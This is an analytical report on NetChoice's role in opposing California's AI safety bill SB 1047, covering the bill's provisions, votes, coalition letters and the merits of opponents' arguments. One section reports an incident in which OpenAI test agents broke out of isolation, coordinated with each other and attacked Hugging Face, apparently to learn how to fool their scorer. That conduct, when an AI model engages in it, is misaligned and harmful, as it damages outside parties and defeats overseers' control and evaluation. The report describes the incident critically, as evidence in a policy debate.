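# NetChoice's opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024

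## SB 1047, NetChoice and how a California bill is opposed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, the Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, was among the organisations that had asked Newsom to veto it.

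SB 1047 dealt chiefly with how companies develop AI models, whereas other states had mostly written rules about what AI systems produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy institute, cited as examples a Utah law on disclosing that a generative system is synthetic and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It judged that no other state effort had caused as much controversy as SB 1047.

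### What the final bill required

The bill went through ten amended versions, so descriptions from the spring or early summer often do not match what Newsom vetoed. He received the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Its main duties would have applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a newly trained model would have counted as covered only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud market prices when training began. The developer would have had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost.

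Suppose a developer spends $150 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model meets both the computing and cost conditions, so it is a covered model. If a second developer trains a model with the same number of operations for $80 million, that model doesn't meet the cost condition and isn't covered.

From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the computing threshold every year by regulation. It could not change the $100 million figure, which the bill fixed in statute and tied to inflation. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Unmodified copies and some modified ones counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer kept certain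 duties towards those. The clause on fine-tuned copies is awkward because, read literally, it covers only copies whose fine-tuning stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million, which would leave out cheap fine-tunes.

What the developer had to guard against was "critical harm", and the bill gave the term four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
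- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public textbook. If the model was part of a larger piece of software, the definition excluded any harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

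Under the bill, before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out the developer's safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The developer also had to publish the protocol. It could redact the published version to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety, but the Attorney General could demand the full text. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

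The standard for these duties was "reasonable care", roughly the caution a sensible person would take in the same position, given the danger. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi described it as the default standard in common law, which does not require anyone to prevent every harm. The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had met it: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a catastrophe would not by itself have proved a breach, nor would a well-written protocol have been a complete defence.

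The June version had instead required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, a phrase that drew objections until Wiener dropped it. That version appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers do not control copies of open-source models that other people run on their own machines, so the bill did not require them to be able to shut those copies down. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut off the resources those customers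 were using.

As amended in August, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the report. Under the June version, audits would have started in 2028, and a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The August amendments removed the division and sent developers' reports to the Attorney General. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work.

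The Attorney General, the bill's main enforcer, could bring a civil action seeking penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For the $150 million model above, those maximums would be $15 million and $45 million. A developer that neglected its protocol but whose model had caused no such harm or threat would not face these penalties, though a court could still order it to comply.

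The remaining provisions protected employees who reported dangers, set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations, and called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the Legislature provided the money.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew as the bill moved through the Assembly, where the privacy committee approved it 8–0 in June, the judiciary committee 9–1 in July and the appropriations committee 11–3 on 15 August. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's changes, and it approved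 them on 29 August by 30 to 9.

Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine, although the amendments in between had mostly made it easier on developers. The spring version, for instance, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* described it, had no cost condition in its definition of a covered model, and a model trained with less computing power could still qualify if its expected performance was similar. The $80 million model in the example would have been covered under that version.

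The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Its main opponents were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI, researchers such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

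The Legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September. He had until 30 September to sign or veto it (CalChamber 2024). He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting chiefly that it sorted models by size and cost instead of by the risk of their use.

### NetChoice and its members

NetChoice was founded in 2001 and is based in Washington. It states in *About Us* that its purpose is to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression", and it favours light regulation. It has mostly fought over online speech, taxes on internet commerce and rules for minors, and it readily goes to court. It has sued Florida and Texas over their content moderation laws and Maryland over a tax on digital business.

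NetChoice is legally a nonprofit trade association, which exists to advance its members' common business interests. ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a summary of its tax filings, lists revenue of $3.2 million in 2020, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023, nearly all of it under the heading "contributions". The figures show that the organisation had grown several times over in a few years, but not how much any one member paid.

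NetChoice spent modestly on lobbying relative to its income. *Big tech ramps up lobbying as industry seeks to thwart legislation* (2024), by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, reports that NetChoice spent $550,000 on lobbying in Washington in the first nine months of 2024. This was a record for NetChoice, but TechNet spent $2.1 million in the same period. For California, CalMatters' *NetChoice*, a profile in a public database of state politics, lists gifts and contributions totaling $196.88, for two dinners in February 2023. None of these figures include member companies' own spending.

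The best evidence of NetChoice's membership in 2024 is a list its general counsel gave a federal court that November (Cleland, 2024, *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland in Support of Plaintiff NetChoice's Motion*). It includes Amazon, Google and Meta, which were all developing large AI models, as well as Alibaba.com, whose parent group also builds them, and X, formerly Twitter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are not listed. The list dates from about ten weeks after the Legislature's vote, and it may not be exhaustive, since Cleland wrote only that the membership "include[s]" these companies. Chon (2024), in *OpenAI to join Washington lobbying group BSA*, reported that OpenAI was joining a different association that summer, the software industry group BSA, to which Microsoft already belonged.

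NetChoice's position on SB 1047 is not reliable evidence of a member's position, or the reverse. OpenAI opposed the bill but was not on NetChoice's membership list. X was on the list, but its owner Elon Musk, who also ran the AI developer xAI, supported the bill. Amazon's position is less clear. The California Target Book, a reference service on state politics, lists a lobbying report in which Amazon named SB 1047 among the subjects it had raised with the governor's office and the Legislature, but the report gives no position and covers October to December 2024, after the veto. A trade association's signature on a letter establishes that the association took a position, but membership alone does not establish whether Google or Amazon asked for the letter, approved it or merely let it pass.

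### Where a group can step in

A California bill has to pass committees and a floor vote in one house, then do the same in the other. In 2024, a bill had to leave its first house by 24 May and pass the Legislature by 31 August, according to NFIB (2024), a small-business association. An opponent can intervene at several points in this process, and each leaves a different kind of record.

Groups can first oppose a California bill in committee. If a group sends a letter before a hearing, the committee's staff list it as a supporter or opponent in their written analysis of the bill. The opponents on that list are the registered opposition. SB 1047 went before six committees, so opponents had six chances to register. A group can also send someone to testify, as NetChoice did on other California bills in 2024. According to CalMatters, the lobbyist Cameron Demetre spoke for it at committee hearings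 in April and June. Appropriations committees can also stop a bill by putting it on the "suspense file", a holding list for measures that cost the state money, and never releasing it. The appropriations committees in both houses put SB 1047 on the suspense file and later released it.

When a bill reaches the full house, groups send floor alerts directly to legislators, which are short notes urging them to vote yes or no. These alerts are harder to trace afterwards. The CalMatters database, for instance, takes groups' positions from testimony and letters to committees, so it could miss a group that sent only floor alerts or wrote only to the governor.

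Opponents' last chance to stop a bill before it becomes law is a veto request, a letter asking the governor to reject it. Groups can send one before the final vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter dated 22 August, asked Newsom for a veto "should it pass the legislature". Chamber of Progress's *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) released the joint letter that NetChoice signed with seven other organisations on 28 August, while the Assembly was still preparing to take up the bill. A veto request sent that early may also be meant for undecided legislators. Other groups sent theirs after the vote, when only the governor's decision remained. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the software and information trade group SIIA, is dated 30 August, and *Request for Veto* (2024), from the national venture capital association NVCA, is dated 12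 September.

Governors can ignore such letters, and Newsom ignored one from NetChoice that same month. Writing for the association on 5 September, Bos (2024), in *Request for Veto*, asked him to veto SB 976, a bill to restrict algorithmic feeds for minors. Newsom signed the bill on 20 September. Opponents can still challenge a bill in court once it is law, and in November NetChoice asked a federal court to block the act.

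## What NetChoice put on record, and when

The only known document on SB 1047 that bears NetChoice's name is the August 2024 joint letter to Newsom, which it signed with seven other organisations. By contrast, NetChoice alone signed its letter on SB 976, written by Bos, its director of state and federal affairs.

Several of the main industry letters against SB 1047 went out without NetChoice's signature. They are evidence only of the signers' positions, even if those signers work with NetChoice on other bills. When NetChoice signs a joint statement, it endorses the whole text, but someone else may have drafted it, and NetChoice may care about only some of the arguments. When NetChoice writes alone, both the arguments and the wording are its own.

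### March to July

Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that calls itself centre-left, wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March to oppose the bill (Chamber of Progress, 2024). The CalChamber coalition wrote to the committee's members on 26 March (CCIA, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet, SIIA and four other associations signed that letter, but NetChoice did not.

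The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 April. Its staff's analysis listed nine registered opponents: the eight signatories of the coalition's letter and Chamber of Progress, which had sent its own. NetChoice was working on a different bill, AB 1949, on protecting minors online. Szabo (2024) asked legislators on its behalf to reject that bill in *California AB 1949 Opposition Testimony*, which is dated the same day as the SB 1047 hearing.

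In June, ten policy specialists, most of them from think tanks and advocacy groups, wrote to Wiener and the Legislature. The letter, published by International Center for Law & Economics (2024), asked Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. Nobody signed for NetChoice. The signers included Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that later signed the joint letter.

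For the 18 June hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 opponents and two groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. NetChoice was not among them. The 19 included the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, so organisations could evidently register opposition without much of a stake in AI.

NetChoice's absence from that list does not establish that it was neutral, because a group could oppose SB 1047 in public without registering with the committee. Of the eight organisations that signed the joint letter in August, only Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were on the June list. R Street was not, although Thierer signed a letter against the bill that same month.

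Chamber of Progress also published its own list of opponents, which was not limited to groups that had written to a committee, on an undated web page titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page quotes the June letter and attacks a clause that would have made developers certify their models under penalty of perjury. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that Wiener removed the perjury penalty in mid-August, so the page probably dates from the summer. It names R Street and Context Fund, another later signatory of the joint letter, but not NetChoice. Chamber of Progress had good reason to advertise NetChoice's support if NetChoice had given it, but the list was incomplete, since it also left out the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

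Neither committee list rules out a later registration. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a dated history of the bill, lists further analyses for the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 1 July, for Assembly Appropriations on 5 August and for the Assembly floor on 21 and 23 August. Groups could also state a position aloud at hearings. At the Assembly Judiciary hearing on 2 July, whose transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Everyone else was to give only a name, an organisation and a position. A lobbyist could therefore have put NetChoice on record against the bill without a letter, and whether one did remains an open question.

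### The joint letter

The copy of the joint letter on NetChoice's website (NetChoice, 2024) is dated only "August 2024". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) has the same text, dated 27 August, and Chamber of Progress released the letter to the press on 28 August. The signatories probably finished it on the 27th and held it for a day, though none of the copies shows when it reached Newsom's office.

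NetChoice's first known statement on SB 1047 dates from between 15 and 27 August 2024. It quotes a letter that eight members of Congress sent Newsom on 15 August, and it objects to the Government Operations Agency's power to revise the definition of a covered model, which in June had still belonged to the Frontier Model Division. The statement came more than six months after Wiener introduced the bill, and after all six committees had approved it.

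The eight signatories, in the alphabetical order of the letter, were:

- Bay Area Council, a business association for the San Francisco region;
- Chamber of Progress;
- Context Fund, which had published its own analysis of the bill;
- Engine, which lobbies for startups;
- NetChoice;
- R Street Institute;
- Silicon Valley Leadership Group, another regional business association;
- TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank.

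No individual signed for any of them, so the letter doesn't show who at NetChoice approved it. Nor does it name an author.

Chamber of Progress is the most likely author of at least part of the joint letter. Its own letter of 11 March called California's tech economy "one of a kind" and praised the state's "engineering talent, world-class universities, and entrepreneurial zeal". The joint letter has the same passage almost word for word. Chamber of Progress's position on CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, is another clue. In April, the Senate committee's staff noted that the group welcomed CalCompute despite opposing the bill, and the joint letter includes a complaint that legislators had since cut CalCompute back to a feasibility study. Chamber of Progress also handled the joint letter's release to the press.

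None of this is proof, because groups in a coalition borrow one another's phrases. Context Fund may also have contributed, since the joint letter cites its analysis when describing opposition among Californian technologists. But no passage points to NetChoice as the author. NetChoice is responsible for the letter's arguments because it signed the letter, but its signature doesn't show that it chose any particular phrase or emphasis.

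### What a veto request could do before the vote

Chamber of Progress released the letter before the legislature had passed SB 1047, so Newsom could not yet veto it. The Assembly voted later that day, and the Senate the day after.

The letter could still influence the legislators who were about to vote. A California bill needs yes votes from a majority of all seats in each house, 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so an absence or abstention hurts it as much as a no vote. A public letter from Bay Area business groups gave hesitant Democrats a reason to abstain and was a sign that the governor might veto the bill anyway. Any effect it had on the vote was too small to stop SB 1047, which passed with seven votes to spare in the Assembly and nine in the Senate.

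It came too late to win changes to the bill. Legislators had last amended SB 1047 on 22 August, and the session ended on 31 August. The state constitution requires a bill to be in print in its final form for 72 hours before the final vote. The signatories didn't ask for changes, arguing that no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault. The policy specialists in June had instead given Wiener a choice between rewriting the bill and withdrawing it.

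The letter also reached Newsom before he had to decide on the bill. It had been public for 12 days when the Legislature presented SB 1047 to him on 9 September. The joint letter was an unconditional request for a veto, whereas the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made its own August request conditional on the bill's passing. NetChoice's request therefore still applied after the votes, and it had no formal need to write again.

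### September

Some opponents wrote again on 6 September, when CalChamber (2024) and 13 other organisations asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The 13 included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had already signed the joint letter, but not NetChoice.

The coalition's 6 September request on SB 1047 carried the names of the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA but not NetChoice, even though NetChoice was working with some of the same groups that week. On 4 September, SIIA (2024) announced that it had joined these three groups and NetChoice in asking Newsom to veto AB 2655, a bill on election disinformation online. Bos's letter on SB 976 followed on 5 September.

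The partners had worked together before. In June, Boender (2024) of CCIA wrote a letter opposing SB 1504, a cyberbullying bill, on behalf of CCIA, the California Chamber, NetChoice and TechNet. NetChoice clearly had the contacts to join the CalChamber coalition's requests and the staff to write its own.

One can only guess why NetChoice did neither, because no document supports one explanation over another. It may have given priority to the bills closest to its usual work and left SB 1047 to others. AB 1949, SB 1504, AB 2655 and SB 976 all concerned minors online or the content platforms carry, whereas SB 1047 concerned how companies build AI models. Or NetChoice may have thought the joint letter was enough, or been wary of a bill on which people connected with its members disagreed.

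The CalChamber letters of 26 March and 6 September, which lack NetChoice's name, came near the beginning and end of the coalition's campaign. They do not show who joined the letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee that SIIA (2024) published in May, or the coalition's 23 August floor alert to the Assembly.

*One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), written to Newsom for NetChoice on 29 September 2025, asks him to veto AB 56, AB 1043, SB 771, AB 1064 and SB 7. It is easy to mistake for a September request on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed exactly a year earlier.

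Lilly's letter and the SB 976 letter are both on NetChoice's website, each with the heading "Veto Request" and the name of the staff member who wrote it. NetChoice evidently publishes at least some of its veto requests, and was already doing so in September 2024. If it had sent Newsom a separate request about SB 1047 that month, the letter would probably be there too. Its absence is a weak reason to doubt that one existed, because NetChoice may not publish everything it sends.

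### Press statements and lobbying disclosures

Other associations commented when Newsom vetoed the bill. CCIA commended him and noted that it had requested a veto. SIIA thanked him for considering the concerns in its letter, and CalChamber issued a statement of thanks from its chief executive, Jennifer Barrera. No similar statement from NetChoice has turned up, and no NetChoice press release on SB 1047 from before the veto has either. Chamber of Progress' release of 28 August lists NetChoice as a signatory but quotes no one from the group.

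Lobbying disclosures could reveal contacts that left no public letter. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the bills they lobbied on and their total spending, but not their positions or their spending on each bill. If NetChoice listed SB 1047 in a filing, that would show it had lobbied on the bill beyond signing the joint letter, but not what its lobbyists had argued or how much they had spent on it. It is unresolved whether any of its 2024 filings lists the bill.

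Facebook and Google, both NetChoice members, together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the Legislature, the governor's office and state agencies in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That figure doesn't show what NetChoice spent opposing SB 1047. It covers the two companies' own lobbying on dozens of policies besides the bill, and the period ended almost two months before NetChoice signed the joint letter.

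## The arguments against the bill, tested

All of NetChoice's known arguments against SB 1047 are in the joint letter, which is three pages long and has four footnotes. Its main argument is about what the law should regulate.

### Misuse or development

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot fully control what people do with their models.
2. SB 1047 would make developers answerable for their models doing no harm.
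3. Laws against the people who misuse AI can deal with any misuse.
4. California should therefore regulate misuse and leave development alone.

NetChoice and the other signatories overstated the bill's requirements when they told Newsom that developers would have to provide reasonable care that their models "won't create harm". The final text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required only reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have met that duty even if a criminal got around its safeguards.

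Wiener had made the same point in June, at the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He said he wanted to reduce risks, not eliminate them. He had also rejected strict liability, under which a developer must pay for any harm even if it was careful.

The signatories supported their second premise by quoting eight members of Congress, who thought it hard or impossible to "certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. The final bill did not require anyone to certify an outcome. The annual statement of compliance had to include the developer's assessment of the harms its model might cause and of the risk that its safety protocol might not prevent them, so an officer could honestly sign one for a model with known remaining risks. The bill's identity checks applied to the largest customers of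 computing clusters, not to people using chatbots.

Wiener overstated his side too. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported in July on a public letter in which he insisted that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety work and a catastrophe had followed. The June version of the bill already allowed a lawsuit over an imminent threat, and the final text let a court order a developer to comply even if nothing had gone wrong. Wiener also told the committee that the bill's liability was far narrower than what developers already faced under tort law, the general law on compensation for harm. That is true of the new liability by itself. But when the committee's vice-chair, Joe Patterson, asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said no, so developers would have faced the new liability on top of the old.

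The CalChamber coalition of business groups made an argument that is harder to answer. CalChamber wrote that someone could take a released model and fine-tune it on data about weapons of mass destruction that the original developer had never used. The coalition compared the developer to an engine designer who is automatically liable for every dangerous car that anyone builds around the engine. The comparison goes too far because the bill made nobody automatically liable.

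Still, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shared some of the concern about holding developers responsible for fine-tuned models. They cited leaked figures that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. Yet the original developer remained responsible for copies fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the computing power in the bill's threshold. Staff doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across that range. The later change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" eased the problem, but developers would still have had to test for what other people might do to their models, including removing the safeguards.

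The third premise is the weakest. The signatories wrote that the Legislature had advanced several bills that would hold bad actors responsible, but they named none. The other AI bills that Wiener mentioned to Goldman dealt with algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and revenge porn, not mass casualties. A person planning a massacre with a biological weapon already faces the heaviest possible penalties, so another law against misuse would add little deterrence. Such a law also couldn't punish anyone for misuse if a model did serious damage without being told to.

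A case of that kind is now before a California court. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta is relying on existing public nuisance law and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. If he wins, opponents of SB 1047 will be able to argue that California could hold developers to account without it. But the suit is against the developer, over how it develops, trains and evaluates its models, which is exactly what the signatories wanted the law to leave alone.

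### Theoretical harms

The signatories also called the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical". They pointed out that nobody had misused a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) to cause mass casualties, and added that new academic research had found language models to be no existential threat. These points support a veto only if one also assumes that the law should wait until such a harm has happened or at least looks much closer.

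The bill's sponsors agreed about the facts. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action told the committee in June that existing models did not pose these risks but that the next generation might, and he did not want to wait for an AI Chernobyl (CalMatters). Wiener cited data privacy and social media as areas where legislators had waited too long. The disagreement was therefore over the unstated assumption that legislators should wait for evidence of harm, and the absence of past catastrophes couldn't settle it. Waiting makes more sense for harms that build up slowly and can be undone than for mass casualties. There is still a case for waiting here, because early rules may cover the wrong models. Committee staff admitted that models above the 10^26 threshold might turn out to be harmless.

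The CalChamber coalition objected that the bill's definition of "critical harm" was broad enough to cover automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign would have qualified only if it caused harm on the scale the definition required.

The signatories' academic evidence is a press release. Their footnote leads to ScienceDaily, which republishes such releases, and the sentence they quoted closely follows the opening of the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). The release describes a study in which Sheng Lu and four colleagues tested whether language models have "emergent abilities", skills that appear as models grow although nobody trained them for the task. The researchers gave models unfamiliar tasks and ran thousands of experiments. They concluded that memory, skill with language, and in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from a few examples)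 could explain the results. A model could, for instance, answer questions about social situations without having developed any understanding of social life.

The bill could not have covered any of the models the study tested. In June 2024, two months before the study appeared at a conference, committee staff put the bill's threshold at roughly ten times the computing power of any existing model. At most, the study's results could support a forecast about larger models.

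The signatories cited the Bath release when discussing misuse, but the release states that people can still misuse the technology. A person who wants help with a weapon needs a model that follows instructions well, not one that learns by itself. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, said in TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi was closer to the signatories, since he thought it premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats. His view is relevant to SB 1047 because committee staff had cited the risk of human extinction in support of the bill, but the bill's threshold for critical harm was far below extinction.

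The Bath release also described language models as inherently controllable and predictable. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the evaluation group METR and its partner Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

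No user had asked for any of this. An internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, among other things (Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

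None of these accounts describes a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. They come closest to the part of the definition covering models that act with limited human oversight, since a person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. But that part also required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. METR's investigation cannot establish the size of the damage because, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, it did not cover the extent of the security breach.

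The break-in would more plausibly have been a reportable "safety incident", if the prototype was large enough to be a covered model. Even then, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have changed little. It ran from when a developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred, and OpenAI went public two days after its first internal alert. The bill's pre-release assessment would not have applied, because that requirement exempted models that a developer was only training or evaluating. OpenAI would still have had to meet the duties that began before training and undergo the yearly audit.

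This incident therefore does not refute the signatories' narrow claim about mass casualties. But it is no longer fair to call the wider danger "entirely theoretical," because AI agents have now attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to, though on a far smaller scale than the bill was meant to address.

### Cloud prices and the $100 million line

The bill's $100 million threshold depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute". The signatories objected that no such average can be found, because cloud companies negotiate prices with each large customer and discount long contracts. They concluded that developers would be at the mercy of the Government Operations Agency.

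Suppose a developer needs 60 million hours of chip time for a training run of just over 10^26 operations. The list price is $2.00 an hour, but big customers get 30 percent off and pay $1.40.

| Price used | Per hour | Cost of the run | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $2.00 | $120 million | Yes |
| Discounted price | $1.40 | $84 million | No |
| Average, if half of all hours sell at a discount | $1.70 | $102 million | Yes |
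| Average, if three quarters do | $1.55 | $93 million | No |

The bill based the cost of training on the average market price of computing power, not on the list price or the developer's own discounted price. But that average depends on how much computing power other customers buy at a discount, and their contracts are usually confidential. The signatories were right that a developer near the cost threshold could not be sure of the figure.

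They were wrong about who would estimate the cost. The bill left that to the developer, and the agency could not change the dollar threshold, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech also explained. The agency's power over the number of operations was also limited. It had to consider, among other things, the computing power used to train models already identified as dangerous and the thresholds in federal rules. If the developer in the example had honestly estimated $93 million and kept a record of its reasoning, it would have had a good defence if the Attorney General later disagreed.

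The signatories did not mention one remaining gap. The bill also tied its largest penalties to the cost of training at average market prices, but it did not defer to the developer's assessment of that cost, so a court would have had to settle the figure. In the example, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10.2 million at an average price of $1.70, and a dispute over that average could change the maximum substantially.

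Policy specialists made a better objection to the cost threshold in a June letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics. Computing gets cheaper quickly, they wrote, so a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and escape regulation. The final text still had this problem. If the average price in the example fell from $1.70 to $1.60, the same run would cost $96 million and no longer be covered. Committee staff had accepted that the Legislature might have to revisit the threshold for this reason. The successor bill, SB 53, combined a computing power test with a test of annual revenue, set at more than $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company's revenue is much easier to establish than an average cloud price.

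### Innovation, Europe and CalCompute

The signatories predicted that the bill would impose burdensome compliance costs and discourage investment, but they gave no figures. The best estimate from the hearings came from Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill. He told the committee in June that safety testing of the models then available took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million (CalMatters). Even $5 million would be 5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Kagan added that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar steps at a summit in Seoul the month before, so they would have had to pay some of the cost anyway.

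However, Painter's estimate covers only testing, not audits, lawyers or the risk of being sued. A voluntary promise also carries no penalties. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers might also train models large enough to fall under the bill. Such groups would find the paperwork harder than Google would.

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce warned the committee that companies might develop AI in neighbouring states instead. Wiener called this a red herring because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. His reply answers the fear that developers could escape the bill by moving, but not the fears that they would offer fewer products in California or that investors would put less money into large models altogether. Neither side produced evidence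 on how large those effects would be.

The signatories cited opposition to the bill from many Californian technologists as a sign of the danger, but their source for that opposition was an analysis by Context Fund, one of the signatories.

Citing a CalMatters article, NetChoice wrote that the EU official Gerard de Graaf had called SB 1047 essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's. It then blamed European regulation for the weakness of Europe's technology sector. But a wish for alignment doesn't show that this bill would do damage, and the two economies differ in many ways besides regulation.

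They also wrote that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the EU AI Act, without naming any. They may have been right about particular duties, most likely the yearly outside audit and the shutdown capability. But SB 1047 would have covered fewer models. The EU's threshold, as committee staff noted, was 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and California also added the cost condition.

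The signatories correctly complained that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study. But the complaint is a weak reason for a veto, which would eliminate the study too. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, set up a consortium to plan CalCompute again (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)).

### Open source

Open-source developers were among the bill's most vocal critics, but the joint letter never mentions open source. The closest it comes is a sentence crediting "competition and openness" for the success of Californian technology, where "openness" could mean open-source models or open markets. The detailed argument about open source came from other opponents, and NetChoice did not put its name to it.

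In their June letter, the policy specialists called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They conceded that it would not ban any existing model, but thought developers could not freely release a powerful model if they were liable for what others did with it. They also argued that safety researchers depend on open models. The CalChamber coalition wrote that the liability would rule out open-sourcing large models, and the venture capital firm a16z made a similar complaint. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, warned that startups would come to rely more on proprietary systems.

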